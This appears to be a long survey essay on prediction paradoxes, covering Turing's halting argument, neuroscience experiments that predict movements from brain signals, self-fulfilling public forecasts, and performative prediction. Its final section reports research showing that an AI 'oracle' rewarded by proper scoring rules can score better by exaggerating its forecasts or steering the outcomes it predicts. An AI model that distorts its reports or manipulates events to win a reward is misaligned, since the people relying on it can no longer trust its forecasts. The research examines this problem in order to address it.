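Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 about computer programs. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. Suppose that someone had written a program, `halts`, that could always tell which. It would take a program and an input, and report whether the program stops on that input. A second program could then use it as follows:

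```
function contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):  loop forever
    else:            stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own code, it loops forever if `halts` reports that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` reports that it will loop. The report is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what `halts` was supposed to do.

Like the box, `contrary` obtains a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite. According to Takács in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Gijsbers concludes from this that a predictor can't always forecast an agent correctly if the agent can carry out the predictor's procedure. This holds whether or not the predictor is physical, and whether or not it reveals anything. For Gijsbers, placing the predictor outside the universe, as Rummens and Cuypers do, is therefore not enough to guarantee correct forecasts. Their predictor still works by a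 definite procedure from the initial state and the laws, and something inside the universe might carry out the same procedure.

Rummens has defended the earlier account. According to Takács, who sides with Gijsbers, Rummens regards the halting argument as an artificial construction with no bearing on physical agents such as people. The default-output example also supports Rummens. Everyone involved can work out which light will come on, so nothing in the example is undecidable. The box only has to reverse one signal, so it doesn't carry out the predictor's procedure.

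Syrakos points out another difference. The halting problem is hard because a program may run forever. Running a program for a trillion steps shows what it does in those steps, but it may be impossible to find out whether it will *ever* do something. Similarly, a perfect simulation of an immortal person might run for a million years without settling whether they will ever take up smoking. This difficulty doesn't arise with the box, because it flashes at a known time.

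Gijsbers could answer that the same argument works with a time limit. If a predictor always finishes within a million steps, a program can run the predictor on itself and do the opposite of the forecast in slightly more than a million steps. This does limit prediction, and it applies to Scriven's chooser, who has to compute the forecast before she can defy it. But it depends on the chooser having enough computing power, and the box needs almost none. Turing's proof and the paradox use the same kind of self-reference, but neither seems to cause the other. Ismael makes a similar point against the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used the halting problem to explain why people feel free. She says that even if someone solved the halting problem, a person who learned the resulting forecast of her decision could still decide otherwise.

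### Predictors that forecast themselves

Takács mainly objects that Rummens and Cuypers treat the predictor and the contrarian as separate things. Popper had argued in 1950 that once a system has information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor would have to forecast itself. He gave both physical and logical reasons why it couldn't. One of the logical reasons relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. Popper asked whether a computer could predict if it would later be able to answer such a question. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could reject mathematical questions and print an error message, which anyone could predict.

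Takács offers a version about a person, Peter, whose brain is a deterministic machine. A computer connected to him calculates his decisions from the state of his brain. That state and the laws governing it imply that he will decide on P. Reading P on the screen changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes him, and a new one would be out of date as soon as he read its result. Takács concludes that no physical agent can predict its own decisions.

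This goes too far, because reading the forecast changes Peter's brain but need not change his decision. A man who is about to order paella and reads that he will may still order it. The calculation has to allow for the effect of reading, but it can succeed if some forecast would still come true after he read it. It must fail only if he would do the opposite of any forecast he read.

Syrakos has a better argument against complete self-prediction. Suppose a computer forecasts the entire contents of its own memory at twice the speed of real time. After ten seconds, its memory contains a description of its memory at twenty seconds, which in turn contains a description of its memory at forty seconds, and so on. The memory at ten seconds would have to contain its whole future, which can't fit into a finite number of bits unless the computer is idle. The argument doesn't apply to forecasts that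 leave out most of the detail. For example, a computer can easily forecast that it will print a report at six o'clock.

In a review of Syrakos's paper, Dzhafarov imagines a demon that tries to predict whether it will move in exactly an hour. The demon knows it can go against any answer it reaches, and falls into what he calls "predictive paralysis". He compares this to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Ismael draws the same comparison but notes that the link between forecast and act is causal and takes time, whereas the liar sentence contradicts itself at once.

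### Whether anything needs explaining

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that the paradox can be resolved without denying that natural oracles are possible. They compare it to telling someone "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow" and adding that, because they have heard this, they will choose not to. The remark is incoherent, and one doesn't need a theory of light cones or laws to see why. They also describe a version without determinism, in which a being receives information from the future and passes it to the device. The result is the same, so determinism can't be the source of the paradox.

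Dorst accepts that the situation is logically impossible and that nobody strictly owes an explanation, but he would still prefer one. He compares this to how mathematicians who have already proved a theorem often look for another proof that shows why it is true. He also compares it to the old question of what happens when an unstoppable force meets an immovable object. The reply that the two can't both exist is correct, but people learn more from being told that forces have no maximum size and that no object is immovable.

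Syrakos explains why the case seems paradoxical by restating the predictor's task in physical terms. Asking the predictor to show whether the last domino will fall sounds like a test of its knowledge. Physically, though, it has to make the domino fall while the block is propping it up, or keep it standing when nothing supports it, and nobody would expect more knowledge to help with that. In another of his examples, a person has to forecast whether a square on a sheet of paper will be filled or empty, but must fill it in to answer "empty".

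He adds that such a device is a contrarian only because of what people take the signals to mean. If everyone agreed to read a press of the box's green button as the forecast "red", every forecast would be true without any change to the wiring.

Relabelling wouldn't work with a person who wants to defy forecasts, because she responds to what a forecast means in any language she understands. Apart from that, Syrakos's diagnosis seems right, and it fits well with Rummens and Cuypers's. Garrett and Joaquin show, without any further theory, that the combination is impossible. Rummens and Cuypers show how a predictor can have all the relevant knowledge and still fail, which is what made the case puzzling. Ismael and Dorst answer other questions about determinism, using light cones and laws respectively, and the box would make its predictor wrong whatever those answers were.

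### Taking or leaving a forecast

Several of these writers hoped to learn something about free will from the paradox. The simplest argument is that free acts must be unpredictable, and the box shows that some acts are unpredictable even in a deterministic world, so determinism leaves room for freedom. Takács accepts part of this argument, agreeing that a free act is one that no predictor could calculate in advance and that free will therefore requires "scientific determinism" to be false. But Takács defines scientific determinism as predictability from within the world, and refuting that doesn't show that any event lacks a sufficient cause.

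Rummens and Cuypers deny both that unpredictability makes something free and that predictability makes it unfree. Nobody who has to tell the box their forecast can predict what it will do, yet the box isn't free. As for predictability, someone might forecast that a man will help his neighbour repair a garden shed. If he sees no good reason to refuse and does help, it is implausible that the forecast has taken away his freedom.

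They suggest instead that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over revealed forecasts. A contrarian always rejects a forecast and a fatalist always follows it, but most people come somewhere in between. They reject a forecast under certain conditions, which Rummens and Cuypers write as

if P is revealed, and a sufficient reason to reject it is revealed too, then A = not-P

A person might have reason to defy a forecast if the forecaster wants to manipulate her, or if the forecast relies on a biological or social influence she hadn't known about. For example, someone who learns that her upbringing explains a preference may decide she no longer wants to act on it. If she would do the opposite of any forecast revealed to her, no forecaster can reveal a true one. Otherwise, she may hear the forecast and fulfil it willingly.

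Whether she can reject a forecast depends on how her brain works. Rummens and Cuypers admit that some urges may be too strong for a person to override, whatever she learns about them. A heavy smoker who hears that he will smoke before midnight may resolve to prove the forecaster wrong and still smoke at eleven. So whether people can reject a forecast is partly an empirical question, and the answer may vary from act to act.

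Ismael describes the same ability more positively. If someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be true, so it can choose whichever answer it likes. She thinks people who ask themselves what they will decide are in the same position, because whatever they decide will be the true answer. A decision works like a forecast that makes itself true. The person deciding therefore doesn't have to discover the answer first, even though an observer may find it hard to predict.

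Philosophers who think that determinism rules out free will can easily reply that a person's response to a forecast is as determined as everything else she does. If she rejects the forecast, an external predictor could have foreseen both the forecast and the rejection. For this reason, Syrakos, who believes that people have free will and that determinism would exclude it, thinks the paradox helps neither side. He had hoped that someone could prove her freedom by simulating her own future and doing something else, but a box with two lights can also do the opposite of a forecast, so doing this would not prove that she is free.

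The reply seems correct. Rummens and Cuypers only conjecture that take-it-or-leave-it control is one ingredient of freedom. They don't show that it is enough, and it seems not to be, since the box also does the opposite of what is forecast. Unlike the box, a person can weigh reasons for rejecting a forecast, and philosophers who think that freedom is compatible with determinism already had that ability in their theories.

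The paradox is more useful against fatalism. In a deterministic world, someone who hears that she will take both boxes can still leave the $1,000 on the table, if she wants to and nothing prevents her. The forecaster would then have been wrong, and no law of nature would have been broken. Many people picture determinism as a force that would make them do what was forecast even if they knew the forecast and tried to resist. Ismael credits Richard Holton with using the paradox against the resignation this encourages.

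## A machine that reads brain signals and announces its forecast

Rummens and Cuypers treated the question of whether people can reject a forecast of their own acts as partly empirical. Neuroscientists in Berlin have since tested something close to this. Their computer monitored people's brain activity for signs that they were about to press a pedal, and turned a light red when it detected any. The people then tried not to press, and could usually stop themselves if the light changed more than about a fifth of a second before they would have started to move.

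### Libet's clock and Soon's two buttons

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that the voltage over the brain's motor areas drifts slowly downwards for a second or more before a person makes a spontaneous movement. They called this drift the readiness potential. It is hard to see in a single recording from the scalp, and their first published example is an average over 512 movements.

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983) compared this signal with the moment when people felt the urge to move. Participants flexed a wrist whenever they liked while watching a dot circle a clock face, then reported where the dot had been when they felt the urge. The readiness potential began at least several hundred milliseconds before the reported urge, even in series of 40 movements that participants described as entirely spontaneous. Many people concluded that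 the brain decides before the person does. But Libet did not forecast the movements; he averaged the recordings afterwards, and his participants chose only when to move, not which of two things to do.

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which people pressed one of two buttons whenever they felt like it. Participants lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and watched a stream of letters. After each press, they reported which letter had been showing when they decided. According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, software trained on the scans predicted the correct button 55 to 60 per cent of the time, up to seven seconds before the reported decision and eight seconds before the press. The earliest predictive information came from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of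 the brain. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, Soon and colleagues put the true lead at up to ten seconds.

Even 55 per cent accuracy is enough for Newcomb's problem, because EDT then values taking one box at $550,000 and taking both at $451,000. However, Soon and colleagues analysed the scans after the experiment, so nobody could have used the forecast to fill a box. Their participants also had no reason to prefer one button to the other. A slight bias in the brain might settle a choice like that but have much less influence on someone thinking hard about a million dollars.

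### A game against the predictor

Maoz, Ye and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset*, made forecasts in time for someone to use them. Their subjects were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. These electrodes give a much cleaner signal than electrodes on the scalp. Each patient played a game against the experimenter in which both raised a hand after a five-second countdown. The patient won ten cents if they raised different hands and lost ten cents if they raised the same one.

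Half a second before the end of the countdown, a computer forecast which hand the patient would raise. It displayed an arrow on a screen behind the patient's back and played a tone in one of the experimenter's ears. The experimenter raised the hand that would win if the forecast was right. This computer actually predicted choices, whereas Shafir and Tversky had only pretended to have a program that predicted their participants' choices.

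Maoz and colleagues ran the live version with two patients. The forecasts were right 72 per cent of the time for one patient and 63 per cent for the other, whose forecasts used settings based on earlier patients. At 72 per cent, a patient loses an average of 4.4 cents a round. The live system could track only ten electrodes. When the researchers later ran a more powerful version on recordings from seven patients, its forecasts made more than four seconds before the signal to move were right about 65 per cent of the time on average, and those made close to the signal 83 per cent. Accuracy reached 92 per cent when the program could skip the three rounds in ten with the least certain forecasts.

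The program used only brain activity, but a record of the patient's earlier choices might also have helped it. *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (2025) reports that players choose rock too often and scissors too rarely, and switch between rounds in fairly predictable ways, although they would do better playing at random.

These patients resembled Scriven's card players because they wanted to be unpredictable and didn't know the forecast. If the screen had been in front of them, they would have had half a second before the signal to move, and up to another half-second after it, to raise the other hand instead. They could probably have done so, but Maoz and colleagues didn't try this. They mentioned studying reversed decisions as a possible use for their system.

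### The Berlin duel

John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers behind the two-button study, said in a press release on the German science news service idw (2008) that nobody yet knew whether a person could still reverse a decision that the brain had prepared. In *Decoding and predicting intentions*, Haynes (2011) proposed testing this by showing people forecasts of their decisions in real time.

Haynes and others then built such a system. Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. The researchers recruited twelve people and dropped two whose readiness potentials were too weak for the computer to detect. The remaining ten played an average of 326 rounds each. In each round, a light turned green, and after waiting two seconds they could press a pedal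 with the right foot whenever they liked, unless the light had turned red. They won a point for pressing while the light was green and lost one for pressing while it was red. Electrodes on the calf showed when the leg muscle became active, on average about 0.3 seconds before the pedal went down.

The experiment had three stages. In the first, the light turned red at random times, and the computer used the recordings to learn what brain activity looked like in the 1.2 seconds before a movement. In the second, the computer checked for this pattern every hundredth of a second and turned the light red when the pattern appeared, but nobody told the participants about the change. Before the third, the researchers told the participants that the computer was trying to guess when they would move, and asked them to be unpredictable.

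Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, report how often each outcome occurred:

| Outcome | Random red light | Red light from brain signals |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed on green | about two thirds of rounds | about one third |
| Pressed after the light turned red | very few | about 20% |
| Started to move but stopped before pressing | very few | about 15% |
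| Light turned red and no movement followed | about the same in both | about the same in both |

When the light changed less than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, people could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before the pedal went down. When it changed earlier, they hardly ever moved. The boundary is gradual and probably varies from one movement to the next. *Probing for Intentions* cites another experiment that used a different method and found a point of no return at about 130 milliseconds.

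The last row of the table is ambiguous. If the light turns red and the person doesn't move, they may have cancelled a movement, or the computer may have wrongly forecast one. Whenever people can defy a revealed forecast, a successful defiance looks just like a forecasting mistake. To distinguish the two, the Berlin group had the computer record its forecast but leave the light green in 40 per cent of the rounds in the later stages. Many of these silent forecasts came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement, so similar forecasts in the other rounds had probably led people to cancel. The group also found a separate sign of preparation to move in the ambiguous rounds. This sign was absent when the light had turned red at random, so at least some of the ambiguous rounds were real cancellations.

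Knowing about the computer didn't help the participants beat it. They won about as rarely in the third stage as in the second, and their readiness potentials had the same shape in all three. *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel*, an early report by Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), interprets this to mean that people have very little control over the brain signals that reveal they are about to move. The participants evidently had more control over the movement itself, since they could cancel it after the signal had begun.

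In the notation used for revealed forecasts, f is "you are about to press". A participant who sees the light early enough doesn't press, so r(f) is the opposite of f and the forecast defeats itself. If the light changes too late, she starts to move her leg anyway, and the forecast is true at least of that movement. Her wish to avoid losing a point is the same in both cases, so whether she behaves like a contrarian device depends on a few hundred milliseconds. However, the participants were following an instruction to stop, so the duel shows how quickly people can act against a forecast but doesn't show how often they would want to.

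### A commitment or an inclination

The duel also shows that a movement need not follow once the readiness potential begins, though the potential could still be one of the movement's causes. On an account popular since 2012, activity in motor areas constantly drifts up and down, and a movement begins when the activity crosses a threshold. If recordings are aligned to the start of each movement and averaged, they will then show a slow rise beforehand, even though the person was not committed to moving until the last moment. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, modelled their results with a threshold of this kind. From 256 neurons, they could predict a decision to move with over 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the time the person reported making it.

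A signal that comes before nearly every movement can still be a poor forecast if it is also common when no movement follows. *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* tested this with 15 people viewing a series of pictures. In some trials they pressed a key to see the next picture, and in others the picture changed by itself after a similar delay. The slow rise appeared before the key presses, but software couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart until about 100 milliseconds before the press. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues argue that earlier studies found longer lead times because they compared brain activity just before a movement with activity from some time earlier. Brain activity drifts, so two recordings taken far apart will usually differ whether or not a movement is coming.

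One of the reviews published with this paper points out that finding no earlier difference among 15 people is weak evidence that there isn't one. The graphs show hints of a difference before the last 100 milliseconds. Another review objects that the experiment compares moving with not moving, rather than intending to move with not intending to, and leaves open whether the early signal causes the movement or merely accompanies it.

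Evidence from animals points the other way. In *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions* (2025), researchers recorded single neurons in eight brain areas of mice and could predict, up to several seconds ahead, when a mouse would act. Electrodes on a human scalp might miss such activity. In the most careful recent test with scalp recordings, predictions were dependable only about a tenth of a second ahead. Using electrodes inside the skull, researchers have forecast live which of two hands a person would choose, half a second before the signal to move, and were right about two thirds of the time.

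The early part of the readiness potential looks more like an inclination than a decision, and the commitment seems to come in the last one or two tenths of a second before the movement. It is unsettled whether the inclination helps cause the movement. Recordings alone can't settle this, because testing it would require changing the signal and seeing whether the movement changed too.

### Slezak's experiment

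The philosopher Peter Slezak thinks signals like these could turn Newcomb's problem into an actual experiment. He had earlier rejected the usual view that the forecast and the choice share a common cause, in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005). If the predictor scanned a brain state from before the decision, he argued, the chooser might still decide differently, so a reliable predictor wouldn't depend on that state. If the predictor scanned the decision itself, the decision couldn't have caused the predictor's earlier act without backward causation. He concluded that the story fits no possible arrangement of causes, that neither choice is right, and that the chooser is really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against herself.

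Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, then proposed an experiment to support this analysis, which he called easily realizable. According to Neal, the experiment would use decisions that scalp electrodes can detect 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of them. A computer could credit a million dollars to an electronic box well within that time. The readiness potential alone would show only that the chooser was about to move. But about 400 milliseconds before a hand movement, the potential becomes stronger on the side of the brain opposite the hand, so the computer could distinguish the two choices if the experimenter assigned one box to the left hand and both boxes to the right.

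Such an experiment wouldn't require impossible causation. If the brain has already made the decision when the computer reads its signals, the decision causes the forecast in the ordinary way, as in Spohn's account, and a follower of CDT who knows this should take one box. If the chooser can still change her mind, as the people in Berlin could, the signal is an earlier state that influences both the forecast and the choice. Slezak is right that a predictor relying on such a state will sometimes be wrong, but Newcomb's problem doesn't require a perfect predictor.

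Neal requires that the chooser have ample time to think once the box is filled, and he calls it "ridiculous" to allow less than half a second. The computer couldn't take its reading and then give her an hour, because a signal that she is about to move her hand is little help in predicting what she will do after an hour's thought. Even in the simple game, predictions made four seconds before the patients moved were much less accurate than those made just before.

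The machine may also have no readiness potential to read. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments, including one by Maoz and colleagues (2019), which suggest that this signal, which Libet found before arbitrary choices, is missing before deliberate ones. Choosing between a million dollars and a thousand is highly deliberate. A machine that has to forecast that choice early enough for the chooser to think, or to hear the forecast and defy it, would have to measure something more lasting than preparation to move, such as her habits or her opinions about decision theory.

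## Public forecasts that come true after people react to them

Unlike the people in the Berlin duel, who were instructed to stop when the light turned red, readers of an opinion poll can react as they choose. They may join the side that is ahead, help the side that is behind, or ignore the poll. A pollster who wants to publish a correct figure has to allow for how millions of readers will react.

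According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani answered this argument for market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the social scientist Herbert Simon answered it for election polls. They proved that some published figure will still be true after people react to it if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the figure never makes the result jump.

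### Why the line has to cross the diagonal

Let p be the vote share that a pollster publicly forecasts for a party, and r(p) the share the party gets after voters have read the forecast. The forecast is self-consistent if r(p) = p.

A square graph shows why such a p exists. The published figure runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom edge, and the result runs from 0 to 1 up the left side. Every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right is a forecast that comes true. The voters' reaction is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom of the square, and it ends on or below the diagonal, because the diagonal ends at the top. So the line must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the published figure at that point is p.

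In symbols, r(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, and a continuous quantity can't change sign without passing through zero. This is the one-dimensional case of a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the shares of five parties.

### Three reactions to a forecast

Suppose that voters who see no poll expect a party to get 40 per cent, and that it would then get 50 per cent. Each point by which a published figure exceeds their expectation adds half a point to the party's vote. Then

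r(p) = 0.5 + 0.5(p − 0.4) = 0.3 + 0.5p

If the pollster publishes nothing, the vote will be 0.5, so a secret forecast of 0.5 would be correct. If the pollster publishes a forecast, the vote will be 0.3 plus half of that forecast. Publishing 0.5 would therefore raise the vote to 0.55, and publishing 0.55 would raise it to 0.575. A published forecast of 0.6 would be correct, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Grunberg and Modigliani called a secret forecast a private prediction, and concluded that forecasting society is difficult mainly because private prediction is difficult.

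Suppose a contrarian hears a forecast of the probability that she will do something, and she does it only if the forecast is 0.5 or less. Her line runs along the top of the square and drops to the bottom just after the middle, so it jumps over the diagonal without touching it. No forecast is true for her, just as no yes-or-no forecast is true for a device that does the opposite of what is forecast.

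A gentler contrarian acts with probability 1 − p when the announced forecast is p. Her line slopes down and crosses the diagonal at p = 0.5, so a forecaster who announces 0.5 is right, and could check this by watching her on many occasions. Repeatedly correcting the forecast would not find this answer. A forecaster who started at 0.3 would see her act 70 per cent of the time, change the forecast to 0.7, see her act 30 per cent of the time, and go back to 0.3. The theorem doesn't require such corrections to settle, since the forecaster can solve p = 1 − p instead.

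But the gentle contrarian could do more to prove the forecaster wrong. On hearing 0.5, she could decide to act, which would make her the sharp contrarian. The forecast of 0.5 also doesn't help anyone guess what she will do next time.

### Whole votes and single choices

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was wrong to use continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers. He also thought the proof was redundant, since everyone knew that published election forecasts had sometimes come true. Simon was still writing on the subject decades later, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

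The objection about whole numbers makes little difference for large electorates. Suppose ten million people vote, and raising the published figure by one vote never changes the result by more than 100 votes. Each one-vote increase then changes the result minus the figure by at most 101 votes. This difference is zero or more when the figure is zero, and zero or less when the figure is ten million. Some figure must therefore be within 50 votes of the result, an error too small to matter to a pollster.

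It makes much more difference when one person chooses between two acts. Barrow (1998) wrote in *In short*, a letter defending his book *Impossibility*, that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to "discrete systems like choices". According to the blog post *Fixed points and free will*, the difficulty is that anyone with at least two options could respond to every forecast by doing something else. Replacing acts with probabilities makes the scale of forecasts continuous, but a person's reaction can still jump, as the sharp contrarian's does.

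Whether a public forecast can come true also depends on what the forecaster has to announce. Suppose that voters favour the underdog, so that publishing a forecast of p gives a party a vote share of r(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. Any published figure above one half leaves the party with less than half the vote, and any figure below one half gives it more than half. The pollster can correctly forecast a tie, but a pollster who must name a winner will be wrong whichever side they name.

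*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* also attacks Simon's proof, arguing that the part most in need of justification is sociological rather than mathematical. That seems right, because the mathematics is elementary and the assumption that people react smoothly is a claim about people. The assumption is reasonable for millions of voters with different opinions, but much less so for one person determined to prove a forecaster wrong.

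### Porridge or prunes

Barrow wanted to reconcile Simon's proof with arguments by Popper and the Scottish brain scientist Donald MacKay that seemed to rule out such forecasts. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay imagined an observer who knows every detail of a woman's brain and predicts whether she will have porridge or prunes for breakfast. The observer could be right if he kept the forecast to himself. But reading it would change her brain, as it did Peter's in Takács's example, and an observer who tried to allow for this would be drawn into "an endless regression" of corrections. MacKay concluded that showing her the forecast only gives her a new opportunity to choose. He thought this distinguished voluntary acts from sneezes, which an observer could predict correctly even if he told the person beforehand.

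The pollster faces the same regress and can avoid it by solving for p, so the regress isn't a good reason to think the task impossible. Fink makes this objection to both Popper and MacKay in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, arguing that a forecast can take its own effects into account from the start.

MacKay had a better argument, which *A critical analysis of Donald M. MacKay's contribution to theology and science* (Coghill, 2023) examines in detail. Suppose the observer does find a forecast that allows for its own effects on the person it describes. The forecast is that she will have porridge. If she believes it, she will have porridge, and if she disbelieves it, she will have prunes. She would be correct to believe the forecast, but she wouldn't be mistaken to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false.

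An eclipse is different, because it will happen whatever she believes. MacKay's *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) describes an eclipse forecast as having a claim to "unconditional assent", meaning that anyone who accepts the theory and the data is logically committed to accepting the forecast. He argued that no forecast of a free choice has this claim on the person choosing, even in a deterministic world.

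The philosopher William Hasker replied that the observer could also foresee whether she will believe the forecast. If her brain and the laws of nature guarantee that she will believe it and have porridge, she cannot disbelieve it. MacKay answered that, as a matter of logic, the forecast would still have been false if she had disbelieved it. Hasker thought this made MacKay's claim true by definition, since no forecast could meet that standard.

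Some forecasts do seem to meet it, though. Coghill mentions that someone who had studied his brain before a hotel breakfast could tell him that he would have the full English without beans. He would believe this, and it would be true. Presumably he would also leave out the beans if he disbelieved it, because he doesn't want them. He would then be correct to believe the forecast and mistaken to reject it, as with the eclipse, even though he could ask for beans. MacKay's argument therefore works only for choices that depend on whether the person believes the forecast.

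Coghill finds a different mistake. Determinism makes it necessary that if her brain is in a certain state, she will have porridge, but it doesn't follow that her having porridge is itself necessary. She can accept the conditional as readily as the observer can, and the porridge isn't inevitable for either of them, so the contrast MacKay wanted between them disappears.

Coghill tries to restore the contrast by comparing two possible worlds. In one, the observer says nothing, and everybody can accept that she will have porridge. In the other, he tells her this, so her brain isn't in the state he described, and Coghill concludes that both breakfasts are still open to her. But this shows only that the old description no longer settles what she will eat, because her new brain state settles it if determinism is true. Fink seems more accurate in saying that she doesn't yet know what she will do,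 and that she needs this ignorance while she deliberates.

Even a reader who wants to refute a forecast may fail. Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) quotes a scene from Alvin Goldman's story of the book of life. A man decides to defy an entry in the book, which he remembers as set for 3:19. At 3:21 he thinks he has refuted it, but he checks the book and finds that the entry was for 3:21 and describes him reading that sentence.

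### What the forecaster has to know

A forecaster can know from a proof that a true figure exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how the whole market works, including how far suppliers believe forecasts. In the election example, if half the voters who would have reacted ignore the poll, the reaction becomes r(p) = 0.4 + 0.25p and the true forecast is about 0.533. A pollster who doesn't know this and publishes 0.6 will see a result of 0.55.

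Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private one is possible.

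The existence result is also less general than it looks. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a model of a whole economy under uncertainty to show that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default on a loan and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, some of the new data reflect the old model's effect on defaults.

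Let D(θ) be the data that appear when the bank uses a model with settings θ. A model θ\* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

θ\* = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ\*))

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. A different model might still do better on the data it would produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

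Perdomo's 2025 paper addresses how to find forecasts that come true, a question the 1954 proofs left open. The forecaster doesn't need to know how people react, and their reactions don't have to be continuous. It publishes forecasts, observes the results and feeds those results to an existing type of learning algorithm. This yields a randomised forecasting rule that passes a chosen set of statistical tests, with errors that shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) similarly extends the definition of stability from single models to random mixtures of them.

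Such a record may mean little for a particular forecast, as the sharp contrarian shows. Suppose a forecaster tells her 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. She always acts on hearing 0.49 and never acts on hearing 0.51. The forecasts average 0.5 and she acts half the time, so the record passes any test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 almost alike. Yet every forecast she hears is badly wrong. Randomising can protect the forecaster's reputation, but it doesn't produce a forecast that the contrarian could read and then fulfil.

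Perdomo also shows that forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply, and still be useless. Suppose someone acts with exactly the probability she is told. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives no clue about when she will act. Forecasts of 0 or 1 would also be perfectly calibrated, and would tell everyone exactly what to expect.

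### Paying for an honest forecast

Some AI researchers have proposed building an "oracle", a system that makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask whether rewarding such a system for accuracy would lead it to make self-consistent forecasts.

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability announced and what then happens. The rule is proper if the forecaster can never expect to earn more by announcing something other than its real belief. Write S(p, q) for the expected score from announcing p when the real probability is q. A proper rule then satisfies

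S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q)

for every p and q. This treats q as fixed. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events, and John McCarthy listed this as an explicit assumption in 1956.

Suppose instead that a proposal passes with probability 0.3 + 0.5p after a forecast of p. The forecaster pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if it passes and p² if it fails, which is a standard proper rule. The expected penalty is

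r(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − r(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

The self-consistent forecast, 0.6, has an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing that the proposal is certain to pass lowers the expected penalty to 0.20, even though the proposal then passes only 80 per cent of the time. So a forecaster who wants the smallest penalty will exaggerate. A commenter on the blog post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the forecaster benefits from making the outcome more predictable as well as from being accurate.

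Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the highest-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even when only one self-consistent forecast exists and people react weakly. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that don't.

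For events with two outcomes, the right scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. Every proper rule corresponds to a convex function G, with expected score G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). Putting r(p) in place of q and setting the derivative to zero gives the size of the exaggeration:

p − r(p) = r′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

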